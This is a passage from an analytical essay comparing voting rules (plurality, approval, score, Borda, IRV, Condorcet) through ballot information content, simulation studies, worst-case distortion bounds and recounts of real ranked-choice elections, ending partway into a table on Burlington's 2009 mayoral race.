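The Center for Range Voting suggests that honest scoring is also partly rational. Exaggeration helps a voter only when scoring the "2 or 3 candidates" likely to win, so voters may as well score the others honestly. If that's right, voters will use the middle of the scale mainly for candidates who can't win. Adding more levels to the scale would then mostly add information about those candidates, which has the least effect on the result.

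It's also unclear how many levels voters can use meaningfully. The Center for Range Voting points to French voters whose scores for a presidential candidate formed three peaks, and concludes that at least seven levels are sometimes necessary. Wolk and colleagues chose six because studies of rating scales find little improvement in reliability beyond six or seven. In *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, Kempe (2019) is more doubtful that people can put numbers on their political preferences at all. A voter who gives a candidate a 3 might as easily have given a 4, even though the two are counted as different scores.

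### What voters fill in

The figures so far are capacities, which ballots reach only if voters use every possibility equally often. In the earlier 100-voter example with L, C and R, everyone who liked L or R best had C second. If we know this pattern, an average ballot carries 1.56 bits under plurality and 1.76 as a ranking, a difference of only 0.2. The second choices of L's and R's supporters add no information by this measure because they're completely predictable from the first choices, but they are the reason C is the Condorcet winner. The number of bits depends only on how varied the ballots are, so it doesn't measure how much a particular preference matters to the result.

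Voters also leave ballots partly blank. FairVote reports that only 71% of voters in American IRV elections rank more than one candidate. Approval voters seem to add less information beyond their first choice. In St. Louis in 2021, they marked an average of 1.6 candidates for mayor, even though two would advance to a runoff, and about 1.1 in each contest for alderman. In a poll about Fargo's 2022 mayoral election, 60% of respondents had marked only one of seven candidates.

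FairVote's explanation for voters marking only one candidate is that marking a second choice can make their favourite lose. That is a real reason, but culture and habit probably matter too. In the survey by Igersheim and colleagues, participants who marked anyone marked an average of 1.24 candidates out of four, and nearly three quarters marked only one. In similar French experiments with 10 to 16 candidates, averages ranged from 2.2 to 3.2, and no more than a quarter of participants marked only one. Igersheim and colleagues suggest that French voters are used to considering several serious candidates because their presidential elections have two rounds.

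An approval ballot with only one name marked can still be complete. In a three-candidate race, it shows that the voter doesn't approve of the other two. If three quarters of voters mark one candidate, a quarter mark two, and the marks are spread evenly over the three candidates, the average ballot carries 2.40 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58. If every voter marks only one, the average is 1.58 bits, the same as under plurality.

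With three candidates, the first two places determine the third, but a voter who ranks only one candidate leaves the other two unordered and omits one bit of information. Score ballots can also leave two candidates unordered. A participant in the online discussion *Approval voting vs instant runoff voting, condorcet, etc* described a very close STAR primary held by the Independent Party of Oregon, in which many voters expressed no preference between the two finalists, even though the ballot let them and that comparison decided the race.

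### What the count uses

Even a complete ranking may contain preferences that the voting rule never uses. Unlike the Borda count and Condorcet methods, IRV does not use a voter's second choice until their first choice has been eliminated.

Under North Carolina's official instructions for a 2007 trial of IRV, which Smith reproduced, two candidates went through to a second count if nobody won outright. Officials put every ballot whose first choice was one of those two in Stack A and didn't look at it again. They looked at second choices only on the remaining ballots, and at third choices only on ballots where neither the first nor the second choice was still in the race.

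With three candidates, IRV uses second choices only from the last-place candidate's supporters, who are at most a third of voters, so at least two thirds of second choices go unused. If all six rankings are equally common, each ballot carries 2.58 bits and IRV uses about 1.9 of them on average (1.58 for the first choice, plus 1 bit for the second choice on a third of ballots). In the 100-voter example, IRV ignores the second choices of the 75 people who supported L or R, all of whom ranked C second.

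Counting the preferences that a voting rule ignores would not always change the winner. Igersheim and colleagues also asked participants to rank their top three of nine candidates. Under IRV, Bernie Sanders was eliminated in third place, and Hillary Clinton then beat Donald Trump. The count never used the second choices of Clinton's and Trump's remaining supporters, but using them would not have helped Sanders, since 51% ranked Clinton above him.

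Reformers disagree about whether a rule should use everything on the ballot. Equal Vote's *STAR Voting and Ranked Choice* objects that under IRV some voters have all their rankings counted and others don't. Cohen, in *Approval Voting Is A Bad Idea*, thinks using less of each ballot is an advantage because it gives voters less to manipulate. FairVote similarly argues that a second choice can't hurt a voter's favourite under IRV because it counts only once the favourite has been eliminated.

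This suggests a trade-off between using more of each ballot and getting honest rankings. Some voters will leave out or change their second choices if a rule uses them immediately, and they have less reason to do so if the rule ignores them for as long as the favourite is still in the race. In one of Weber's examples, a voter values three candidates at 10, 5 and 0 and thinks the closest race is probably between the first two. Under the Borda count, this voter does best by ranking their second choice last, so the rule counts a ranking that is partly false.

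### Ten names and three viable candidates

Suppose ten names are on the ballot and three candidates are viable. A full ranking carries 21.8 bits, but the order of the three viable candidates accounts for only 2.58 bits, or 12% of the total, because there are only six possible orders. Each of those six orders appears in 604,800 different rankings, depending on where the voter puts the other seven names. With the 91 names on the ballot in LaSalle–Émard–Verdun, a full ranking would carry about 466 bits, and the order of three viable candidates would still account for 2.58 bits.

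Under a Condorcet method, if one of the three is the Condorcet winner, the other 19.2 bits don't affect who wins. Under IRV, they don't matter if the other seven candidates are eliminated first. They can matter under the Borda count, because each name a voter places between two viable candidates widens the gap between them by a point. A voter who ranks two viable candidates first and tenth gives the first a nine-point advantage, compared with one point from a voter who ranks them first and second. So rankings of the other seven can change the result, partly by giving some voters more weight in the contest between the leaders.

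A ballot that limits how many candidates voters can rank can still record their full order of the viable ones, provided that voters include enough of them. If voters can rank only three of the ten candidates, there are 720 possible ballots, or 9.5 bits. A voter who lists at least two of the three viable candidates has still ordered all three, because any viable candidate left off the list ranks below those on it. If a voter lists three minor candidates, the ballot doesn't show how they would order the viable ones.

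Equal Vote cites a study of four IRV elections in which 9.6% to 27.1% of ballots dropped out before the last round, and a review of 98 elections in which the average was 10.8%. Some of the voters who cast these ballots may have had no preference between the finalists, but the others had a preference that wasn't counted in the last round.

Shorter rankings change the winner less often when voters agree more. *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) compared short and full rankings in simulations with four candidates and 100 voters. Under the Schulze method, also called Beat Path, rankings of two names gave the same result as full rankings 97% of the time when voters' preferences were fairly similar, and 72% of the time when their rankings were random.

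Advocates of longer rankings can reply that nobody designing a ballot knows for certain which three candidates will be viable. A ranking of ten names covers all 120 possible groups of three, so it orders whichever three turn out to be viable. An approval ballot is less reliable. If voters marked the ten names at random, about a quarter of ballots would mark all or none of the three viable candidates and would have no effect on the race between them. Real voters can avoid most of this waste by looking at the polls, but only if the polls are clear. Sometimes more than three candidates are viable. In California's State Senate District 24, where five candidates were close, a full ranking of those five would have carried two bits more than an approval ballot.

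Ranking every candidate can be difficult, though. According to *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019), people often assume that a voter can rank at most five to nine candidates. An election can instead collect less information at a time over more rounds. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) discusses a rule that starts each candidate with one point per first choice. Voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those who still have any, and the last candidate with points wins. With ten candidates, each voter names two, which takes about 6.6 bits instead of the 21.8 needed for a full ranking. The rule still offers the best worst-case guarantee that any non-random rule using rankings can.

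That rule isn't practical for a public election, because voters would have to act one after another. But it shows that much of the length of a full ranking comes from collecting every comparison at once, before anyone knows which ones will matter. A two-round election shortens the ballot in a similar but cruder way, since voters compare the finalists only after learning who they are.

The other reply is that preferences about losing candidates are worth recording even if they don't affect this election. They show how much support a small party has, which could influence other parties' policies or help the small party become viable later. The survey by Igersheim and colleagues suggests that approval ballots reveal more of this support than plurality ballots do. With four candidates, switching from plurality to approval raised the Libertarian Gary Johnson from 8% to 21% and the Green Jill Stein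 from 4% to 12%, while Clinton and Trump each gained only about two points. Johnson and Stein, who had no chance of winning, received more than four fifths of the net increase.

The Center for Range Voting calls this kind of gain the "nursery effect" and thinks score voting produces more of it. In its 2004 poll, the Libertarian Michael Badnarik got 0.6% under approval voting and 9% under score voting. Those figures aren't directly comparable, because a candidate can collect a sizeable share of the possible points from people who would never vote for them. In the 2016 survey with nine candidates, Darrell Castle of the Constitution Party was the first choice of 0.2% of participants and 2% approved of him, but his average score was 0.95 out of 5, or 19% of the maximum. Few people can have known much about Castle, so many of those points probably came from voters who were unsure how to score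 him.

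## How much better the winner is under richer ballots as the field grows

In *Approval Voting*, Weber gives a formula for the effectiveness of a voting rule:

(A − C) / (B − C)

Here A is a voter's expected utility if the rule picks the winner, B if the candidate with the highest average utility wins, and C if the winner is picked at random. If A, B and C are 58, 60 and 50, the rule's effectiveness is 8/10, or 80%.

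### Weber's figures for two to ten candidates

Weber assumed a large electorate of sincere voters, with each voter's utility for each candidate drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With k candidates, plurality then has an effectiveness of √(3k)/(k+1), and the Borda count has √(k/(k+1)).

| Candidates | Plurality | Vote for half | Borda | Borda's lead over plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
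| 2 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 0 points |
| 3 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.6% | 12 points |
| 4 | 69.3% | 80.0% | 89.4% | 20 points |
| 5 | 64.5% | 79.1% | 91.3% | 27 points |
| 10 | 49.8% | 83.0% | 95.3% | 46 points |

The "vote for half" column comes from *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*, endolith's transcription of Weber's original work. Under that rule, every voter marks half of the candidates, or as close to half as possible. Approval voting has an effectiveness of 87.5% with three candidates, slightly above the Borda count. Weber didn't know its effectiveness with four or more.

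No rule reaches 100% effectiveness with two candidates, because the ballots don't show how strongly anyone prefers one to the other. As candidates are added, plurality gets worse and the Borda count gets better. In this model, the effectiveness of a rule that adds up points equals the correlation between the points a voter gives the candidates and the voter's utilities for them, with both measured from that voter's own average. With ten candidates, a voter's favourite is worth 0.91 on average, the second choice 0.82, and so on down to 0.09 for the last. Plurality gives one point to the favourite and none to the rest, so it treats a candidate worth 0.82 like one worth 0.09. Borda points fall in equal steps, as the average utilities do.

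A voter's ranking also becomes a better guide to utility as the number of candidates grows. The first choice of two might be worth 0.9 or 0.3, but the third choice of ten is probably worth close to 0.73. This is why the Borda count approaches 100% in very large fields, while plurality approaches 0%, which is no better than picking at random.

With only three candidates, adding detail to the ballot helps much less. Moving from plurality to a ranking or an approval ballot raises effectiveness by about 12 percentage points. The next improvement comes from a ballot that shows both the ranking and whether the middle candidate is closer to the top or the bottom. Weber's best rule for that ballot gives 4 points to the favourite, 3 or 1 to the middle candidate and 0 to the last, and its effectiveness is 90.1%. If voters could honestly place the middle candidate anywhere between the other two, effectiveness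 would be √(5/6), or 91.3%. No rule can beat that in this model unless the ballots also show how much one voter cares compared with another. So with three candidates, even a very detailed score ballot that everyone fills in honestly is less than four percentage points better than an approval ballot.

Small differences between good rules also depend on how utilities are distributed. With three candidates, approval is slightly better than the Borda count under Weber's uniform distribution, but Smith found that the two are exactly equal if utilities follow a bell curve. Both then have an effectiveness of 84.6%, against 73.3% for plurality, so their lead over plurality is still about 11 points.

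### Merrill's simulations of Condorcet winners

Effectiveness measures average utility, but many people think the Condorcet winner should win. In *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, Merrill (1984) simulated elections to see how often seven rules chose that candidate. The table shows the results for 25 voters with random rankings, as reprinted in Vandercruyssen's *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections* (1999). The results cover only elections that had a Condorcet winner.

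| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 79.1% | 62.1% | 42.6% |
| Approval | 76.0% | 67.1% | 61.3% |
| Top-two runoff | 96.2% | 83.6% | 61.3% |
| IRV | 96.2% | 89.1% | 77.9% |
| Borda | 90.8% | 86.2% | 84.3% |

IRV's lead over plurality is 17 points with three candidates and 35 with ten. The top-two runoff necessarily matches IRV with three candidates but trails it by 17 points with ten. A city with three serious candidates could therefore get all of IRV's advantage on this measure from a top-two runoff, if the same people voted in both rounds.

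The ranking of the rules also changes with the size of the field. IRV beats the Borda count with three or five candidates but loses to it with ten. Approval voting does worse than plurality with three candidates, although it was the best of Weber's three main rules on average utility. These two results are compatible because a Condorcet winner may have a slim majority against each rival while another candidate has more intense support, and an approval ballot captures some of that intensity. With three candidates, then, whether a richer ballot gives a better winner can depend on how we define "better".

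Merrill also ran simulations in which voters and candidates had positions on one or more issues. Across both kinds of simulation, the Borda count did well on average utility and on choosing Condorcet winners, plurality did badly on both, and approval, runoffs and IRV were generally in between. Vandercruyssen later ran 10,000 random elections for each number of candidates from two to 20 and found that the Borda count still chose the Condorcet winner more than 80% of the time.

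### Bayesian regret with five candidates

Score voting's reputation as the best rule rests largely on Smith's simulations. Smith measured Bayesian regret, which is the average utility a rule loses by not always electing the best candidate. To compare Smith's results with Weber's, we can convert regret to effectiveness by dividing a rule's regret by that of a random winner and subtracting the result from one.

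In one of Smith's simulations, 20 voters had random utilities for five candidates. In another, 50 voters judged five candidates on two issues. All voters in the table vote honestly.

| Rule | Random utilities | Two issues |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Borda | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| Approval | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Condorcet | 85.2% | 85.4% |
| IRV | 78.5% | 76.3% |
| Plurality | 67.6% | 62.3% |

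Score voting beats plurality by 29 points in the first simulation and 32 in the second. Both simulations have five candidates. The first agrees well with Weber's formulas, which give 64.5% for plurality and 91.3% for the Borda count with five candidates. If the formulas also work well for three candidates, the Borda count's lead over plurality would fall from 24 points to about 12. Score voting's lead would probably fall to about 16, the difference between plurality's 75% and the 91.3% limit for three candidates.

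Smith's larger study varied the number of candidates from three to five, along with the number of voters and issues and other assumptions. Score voting had the lowest regret in all 720 combinations, to within statistical noise. This is good evidence that honest score voting comes first even in small fields, but the size of its lead is still an open question. A second study covered only elections with a left, a middle and a right candidate. Score voting was the best practical rule overall, but apart from one deliberately bad rule, each rule beat each of the others in at least some of the 623,700 situations.

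How people vote can change these figures more than the type of ballot does. When the voters with random utilities exaggerated strategically, score and approval voting both fell to 79%, and plurality and IRV fell to 39%. Score voting with strategic voters was barely better than IRV with honest voters.

Simulations of Voter Satisfaction Efficiency, the reformer Jameson Quinn's name for effectiveness, put the rules in a similar order. But the gaps between the rules can shrink by half without changing their order, so a city with three candidates can't use a ranking from a five-candidate simulation to estimate how much it would gain from changing rules.

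### Three candidates with real voters' ratings

Random utilities, like random rankings, make nearly every large election almost a tie. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tried to avoid this problem by using surveys in which Germans rated politicians. They took every group of three politicians from 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008, treated each group as an election, and used the ratings as utilities. This gave 126,637 elections, in which they compared 54 rules.

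Their measure was how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total utility:

| Rule | Best candidate elected |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 90.3% |
| IRV | 94.5% |
| Minimax (Condorcet) | 95.2% |
| Approval | 95.4% |
| Borda | 95.4% |
| Score, using both ends of the scale | 95.5% |

Score voting reached 100% when voters used their raw ratings as scores, but only because the same ratings were used as the utilities. When each voter gave their favourite the top score and their last choice the bottom one, score voting was 0.1 percentage points better than approval.

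These percentages differ from effectiveness because they count a narrow miss of the best candidate as a failure, even though it loses little utility. Green-Armytage and colleagues also calculated average utility, but didn't report it because they judged the results too similar. They repeated the comparison with American survey data and four mathematical models, and concluded that most rules do about equally well, except for a few that do poorly, including plurality.

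With three candidates and fairly realistic opinions, switching from plurality to almost any of the better rules makes the best candidate win in about one more election in every 20. The choice among the alternatives matters much less, because all of those in the table are within about a percentage point of one another.

The German elections may make every rule look too good. Many of the groups of three must include someone widely disliked or two politicians far apart in popularity, which makes the best candidate easy for any rule to pick. In a real contest, the third candidate often runs because they have a chance of winning. On the other hand, the surveys had no campaign or strategic voting. In a real plurality election, supporters of the weakest candidate could partly make up for the ballot's limits by switching to a stronger one.

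### Worst-case guarantees

Averages can hide rare but very bad results. Some computer science research instead looks for the worst winner a rule could elect, given the ballots. In the version called metric distortion, voters and candidates are points in a space, and voters prefer candidates who are closer to them. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio between the winner's average distance from the voters and the smallest average distance of any candidate.

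Even with two candidates, this ratio can be as high as 3. Suppose A and B are two miles apart. Half the voters live next door to B, and the other half live midway between the two but slightly prefer A. The ballots are tied, so a rule might elect A. On average, A is 1.5 miles from the voters and B is 0.5 miles away. If we swapped the positions of A and B, a rule that elected B would do just as badly, so no rule can guarantee a ratio below 3 without using chance.

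A third candidate makes plurality worse. Suppose B and C are neighbours who live two miles from A. Two thirds of voters live beside B and C and split their votes evenly between them, so A narrowly wins with the remaining third, who live midway between A and the other two. Voters live 5/3 miles from A on average and 1/3 of a mile from B, a ratio of 5. With m candidates, the worst ratio is 2m − 1, because the people living beside the better candidates can split their votes m − 1 ways.

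Full rankings can avoid this problem. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) proves that a rule using them can keep the ratio to at most 3, however many candidates there are. Not every ranked rule does this. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), the ratio for the Condorcet method Ranked Pairs grows with the square root of the number of candidates, although researchers had once expected it to achieve 3.

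Sun and Zhu (2026), in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*, worked out what happens when voters rank only their first and second choices:

| Candidates | Plurality | Best rule, top two ranked | Best rule, all ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 3.83 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 4.12 | 3 |
| 10 | 19 | 9 | 3 |

With three candidates, a ballot that lists a first and second choice gives the full ranking, because the remaining candidate must be third. With four or five candidates, such a ballot does nearly as well as a full ranking, but its value falls quickly after that. From six candidates on, the best possible ratio with these ballots is one less than the number of candidates.

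For a particular set of plurality ballots, Sun and Zhu's formula gives a worst-case ratio of 2/v − 1, where v is the winner's share of the vote. The ratio is 6.1 in LaSalle–Émard–Verdun, where the winner had 28.2%, and 3.4 in a 45/40/15 election. Adding names that nobody votes for doesn't change it. The table's large figures for plurality with many candidates, such as 181 for a ballot with 91 names, require a winner with a tiny share of the vote, which can happen in a crowded primary but seldom does in a general election.

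Plurality can still elect a poor winner in a large, evenly divided field when the assumptions about voters change. In *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024), voters are more likely, but not certain, to rank a closer candidate higher, and plurality's worst case still grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

### Bits per vote and the worst case

The worst-case approach can also be used to study how much information voters need to provide. Chen and colleagues cite a result by David Kempe in the metric model for elections with a single round of voting in which everyone uses the same kind of ballot. If each ballot carries b bits and there are m candidates, the worst ratio is at least some constant times m/b. With a fixed amount of information per ballot, the worst-case guarantee therefore weakens as the field grows.

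Kempe also proved a more exact limit for partial rankings, as *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) reports. If voters rank their top t of m candidates, no rule can guarantee a ratio below (2m − t)/t without using chance. For a top-three ballot, this limit is 5.7 with ten candidates. With five, it is 2.3, which is below the limit of 3 that applies anyway.

Polls can replace some of the information on the ballot. Chen and colleagues report that Frank and Peters showed approval voting after a plurality poll can keep the ratio to 2 + √5, or about 4.2, which is worse than 3 but doesn't grow with the number of candidates. Approval ballots evidently work much better in the worst case when voters know who the leading candidates are.

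*Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, by Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, drops the assumption that preferences come from distances. Instead, each voter's utilities for the candidates add up to one and can be split among them in any way. Distortion is now the best candidate's total utility divided by the winner's.

Under these weaker assumptions, the worst case for plurality grows in proportion to m². The winner might have only 1/m of the votes, from people who value every candidate at about 1/m and slightly prefer the winner. Everyone else might value the winner at zero and the same other candidate at nearly a half. The winner's average utility is then about 1/m², and the other candidate's is close to a half.

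Even with full rankings, a rule that doesn't use chance can't improve on the m² worst case by more than a constant factor, because rankings don't show whether a first choice is worth almost everything to a voter or barely more than the rest. If each voter instead names only a favourite and says whether that candidate's value is above or below a set level, the worst case grows only as m√m. With ten candidates, a voter can fill in this ballot in 20 ways, compared with more than three million for a full ranking.

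This result supports reformers who want ballots to show strength of preference, and it counts against the idea that a longer ballot is always better. But it depends on voters reporting strength honestly on a shared scale. It also concerns growth rates, which leave out constant factors, so we can't infer from it whether the extra bit would beat a ranking when there are three candidates.

*Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, a 2020 follow-up by Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, establishes the best possible trade-off, apart from logarithmic factors. With m candidates, each voter must provide about m/d bits to guarantee a ratio of d. If the election chooses its question to voters at random, about m/d³ bits is enough. For a given guarantee, the information needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates. This suggests that a contest among three needs about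 a third as much information per voter as a contest among ten, though with so few candidates the actual saving could be larger or smaller.

Worst-case comparisons can exaggerate the difference between rules because they are based on voters' preferences being as bad for each rule as the ballots allow. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) argues that distortion fits ordinary judgements about voting rules better when the model includes some randomness in how people vote.

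### IRV and Condorcet methods with three and four candidates

A recent dispute concerns IRV and Condorcet methods, which use the same ranked ballot. In their 2024 article *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz argued that IRV does little about political polarization and that Condorcet methods would elect more moderate winners. They used a large American survey to place voters in each state on a line from strong Democrat to strong Republican. They picked four voters at random to be the candidates, assumed that everyone ranked all four from nearest to farthest, and repeated this 100,000 times for each state. IRV winners were usually much further from the median voter than Condorcet winners.

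McCune and colleagues rebuilt the model with more realistic voters, some of whom rank only the candidates near them, stay home if no candidate is close, or misjudge where candidates stand. They also placed voters by stated ideology instead of party loyalty, which produced three clusters in most states. To study polarized electorates, they made a second version by moving most of the middle cluster to the left or right.

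The table shows how much further the average IRV winner was from the median voter than the average Condorcet winner was, across all states.

| Electorate and field | Ideal voters | Nearby candidates ranked | Rankings cut short at random | All three realistic features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clusters, 3 candidates | 11% | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Three clusters, 4 candidates | 30% | 6% | 17% | 8% |
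| Two clusters, 4 candidates | 41% | 3% | 18% | 6% |

Removing one candidate cuts the gap for ideal voters from 30% to 11%. In the four-candidate races, most of the gap disappears if voters rank only candidates near them, but about half remains if they cut their rankings short at random. The result therefore depends on why voters leave candidates off their ballots, and McCune and colleagues say nobody has studied that thoroughly.

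The gap closed mainly because Condorcet winners became less moderate. In four-candidate races with two clusters, realistic voting increased the average Condorcet winner's distance from the median from 0.101 to 0.173, on a line one unit long, and the average IRV winner's from 0.142 to 0.183. When supporters of the left and right candidates don't rank the centrist, even though the ballot lets them, a Condorcet method can't take into account that they would accept one.

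One exception is Michigan's three-candidate races with two clusters, where IRV winners were still 19% further from the median under the most realistic assumptions. Two rules can also elect different people even when their winners are equally moderate on average. In one set of four-candidate Michigan elections, IRV and Condorcet methods chose different winners about 35% of the time, though their winners were about equally far from the median. IRV more often chose someone in the middle or slightly to the left, while Condorcet methods more often chose someone slightly to the right.

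Plurality is also an exception to the convergence. With three clusters, three candidates and all the realistic features, the average plurality winner was 16% further from the median than the average Condorcet winner, compared with 3% for IRV. As in the German surveys, replacing plurality mattered more than which alternative replaced it.

Supporters of Condorcet methods can reply that voters might rank more candidates if the rule made better use of their rankings. McCune and colleagues doubt this because many voters already rank only one candidate under IRV, where doing so gains them nothing. They also suggest that candidates would have more reason under a Condorcet method to ask supporters not to rank anyone else, since a supporter's second choice could help a rival. There was no public election under a Condorcet method to settle the question.

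### Is a gap of 12 points small?

Even with three candidates, the differences Weber found are arguably large enough to matter. Plurality misses 25% of the possible gain and the Borda count misses 13.4%, so switching from plurality to Borda removes almost half of the loss. In the German surveys, plurality failed to elect the best candidate about twice as often as the Borda count or approval voting did. Even modest improvements would add up in a country that holds hundreds of elections a year.

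Weber's model is a poor guide to how much voters would gain in absolute terms. In the transcription's results for 30 voters and three candidates, the winner's average utility on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.534 under plurality and 0.539 under the Borda count, against 0.5 for a random winner. With a million voters, the model's independent opinions nearly cancel out, so even the best candidate's average utility would be only about 0.0002 higher than a random one's. Real candidates can differ far more because voters' opinions are related, as when a corrupt candidate is bad for nearly everyone.

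Correlated opinions can make plurality's average results better or worse. If one candidate is clearly the best, most rules will elect them. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) showed that rules such as Borda and approval can often pick a near-optimal winner in a large population if opinions are regular enough in certain ways. But if two similar candidates split a majority's votes, plurality can elect someone most voters strongly dislike. Independent utilities rarely produce that pattern, so Weber's average may understate how badly plurality does in the elections that worry reformers.

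Adding hopeless candidates to a comparison can also make the differences look smaller than they are. Suppose the average utilities of three viable candidates are 62, 60 and 58. If plurality and the Borda count have their usual effectiveness for three candidates, their winners are worth 61.5 and 61.7 on average. Now add seven candidates worth 30 each who attract no votes. The winners are the same, so voters are no better off under either rule. But a random candidate is now worth only 39 instead of 60, so the effectiveness of plurality rises to 98% and that of the Borda count to 99%. The gap between them falls from 12 percentage points to one.

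For this reason, the fairest comparison includes only the viable candidates, and Weber's 12-point gap for three candidates is more informative than a figure that includes everyone on the ballot. Where four or five candidates are regularly viable, as in some open primaries, the case for a richer ballot is much stronger, because the gap is 20 points with four candidates and 27 with five.

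## What real ranked ballots show: how often rules disagree and how many candidates matter

Many places that use IRV, or its multi-seat version, the single transferable vote, publish every ballot after an election. Researchers can recount those ballots under any other ranked rule, or under plurality by counting only the first choices. If the winner stays the same, the choice between the two rules made no difference to the result with those ballots.

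In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) cleaned the ballots from 421 US elections before recounting them. They removed write-in candidates, who never had more than 1.6% of first choices, and moved lower choices up to fill skipped ranks. If a voter gave two candidates the same rank, Fox and Bruyns dropped that rank and everything below it. In head-to-head comparisons, they counted a ranked candidate as preferred to an unranked one, and ignored ballots that ranked neither.

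Recounts can't cover approval or score voting, because a ranking doesn't show which candidates a voter would have approved of.

### How often the winner changes

In 2024–25, a team at the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analysed about 4,000 ranked elections, including about 2,000 political elections from the United States, Australia and Scotland. IRV and Condorcet methods chose the same winner in the vast majority of them, and the team concluded that the choice between these methods makes little practical difference.

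*Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) reports how often each pair of rules disagreed. Most of the 452 single-seat political elections in the study took place in the United States. All the rules tested elected the same candidate in 88.1% of these elections.

| Same winner as | Borda | Condorcet | IRV |
|---|---|---|---|
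| Plurality | 91.4% | 92.7% | 93.1% |
| Borda | | 95.6% | 95.1% |
| Condorcet | | | 98.4% |

Plurality disagrees with the other three rules more than they disagree with one another. IRV and Condorcet agree with each other most often, even though IRV ignores most second choices and a Condorcet method uses them all. The preferences that IRV ignores would rarely have changed the winner.

McCune and McCune compared seven rules on more than 200 American elections and found that the choice of rule matters less often than much of the theoretical literature suggests. Fox and Bruyns report that the lowest rate of agreement between any two rules in that study was about 76%, for plurality and one version of the Borda count. In *RCV Election Data*, Olson processed 382 files of official ballot data. In 20 of them, or about 5%, the ranked-choice winner was not the candidate with the most first choices.

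These studies share many elections, and several draw on the same public archive of ballots, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Leaving out the easy races

If one candidate has a majority of first choices, plurality, IRV and every Condorcet method must elect that candidate. This was the case in 228 of the 421 elections (54%) in Fox and Bruyns' collection. Calia and colleagues mention Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won easily because Bernie Sanders, his last remaining rival, withdrew while people were still voting. Agreement in a race like that doesn't show how the rules handle three serious candidates.

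*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) covers 182 American elections in which no candidate had a first-round majority. IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of them, and another had no Condorcet winner. In three elections, removing one or more losing candidates would have changed the IRV winner.

The table gives separate rates for all elections and for those without a first-round majority.

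| Outcome | All elections | No first-round majority |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner loses under IRV | At most 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Condorcet winner loses under Borda | 2.6–5.5% | 6–10% |
| Condorcet winner loses under plurality | 7.3% | About 16% |

The 0.7% combines Graham-Squire and McCune's 181 elections that had a Condorcet winner with at least 100 other American elections that they say had a first-round majority. The Borda figures come from Fox and Bruyns, with the majority races subtracted. The 16% is an estimate, because Calia and colleagues didn't separate elections with a majority from those without one. It assumes that 46% of their elections had no majority, as in Fox and Bruyns' collection.

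Excluding the easy races roughly doubles how often plurality and Condorcet methods disagree. IRV still disagrees with Condorcet methods in close to 1% of the remaining races, so easy races can't be the main reason that IRV and Condorcet methods agree.

Calia and colleagues found that those two rules agreed 98.4% of the time, which implies about seven disagreements, more than Graham-Squire and McCune found. Calia and colleagues' collection includes elections outside the United States. It also includes Vermont precincts as separate entries, so it may count parts of one close election several times.

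Elections in private organisations seem to produce more disagreement between voting rules. Calia and colleagues also recounted 69 elections held by trade unions and similar bodies, most of which had fewer voters. All the rules agreed in only about two thirds of these elections, and plurality matched the Borda count in 77%. IRV still elected the Condorcet winner in 98.5% of the elections that had one.

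### Short ballots and the Borda count

Calia and colleagues found that across 430 of these elections, 41.8% of voters ranked only one candidate and 26.4% filled every place on the ballot. If all voters ranked only one, every rule would elect the plurality winner, so short ballots probably account for some of the agreement between rules.

Short ballots also make the Borda count ambiguous. Suppose a voter in a three-candidate race ranks only A, and first, second and third place are worth 3, 2 and 1 points. A could get 3 points and the others nothing, or A could get 3 and the others 1.5 each. A third version, meant to discourage short ballots, gives A only 1 point. Fox and Bruyns tested these three versions and two others with larger point gaps between the top ranks. All five elected the same candidate in 384 of the 421 elections, or 91%. The five versions therefore disagreed with one another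 more often than IRV disagrees with Condorcet methods.

Rules can also disagree when both leading candidates have many first choices. In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president, Donovan Richards led Elizabeth Crowley by 80,491 first choices to 80,299, with 34,306 for a third candidate. Richards also beat Crowley head to head by about 1,100 votes, so plurality, IRV and Condorcet methods all elect him. But Crowley was the second choice of about 3,000 more voters than Richards was, and all five versions of the Borda count elect her.

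The rules also disagreed in the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election. James Bray won under plurality, IRV and Condorcet methods, but the Borda count put a rival ahead by 94 points out of more than 39,000. Bray had more first choices, while the rival had more second choices and appeared on about 200 more ballots. In both elections the two leading candidates were nearly tied, and Calia and colleagues say disagreements are most common in such close races.

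### Burlington, 2009

The 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, had three serious candidates, and each of them won under at least one of the main voting rules. Kurt Wright, the Republican, had 33% of first choices. Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent, had 29%, and Andy Montroll, the Democrat, had 23%. Dan Smith, an independent, had 15%, which raised N to 3.8.

After Smith and the minor candidates were out, the ballots looked like this, according to Graham-Squire and McCune:

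| First choice | Second: Kiss | Second: Montroll | Second: Wright | No second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | | 1,289 | 3,297 |
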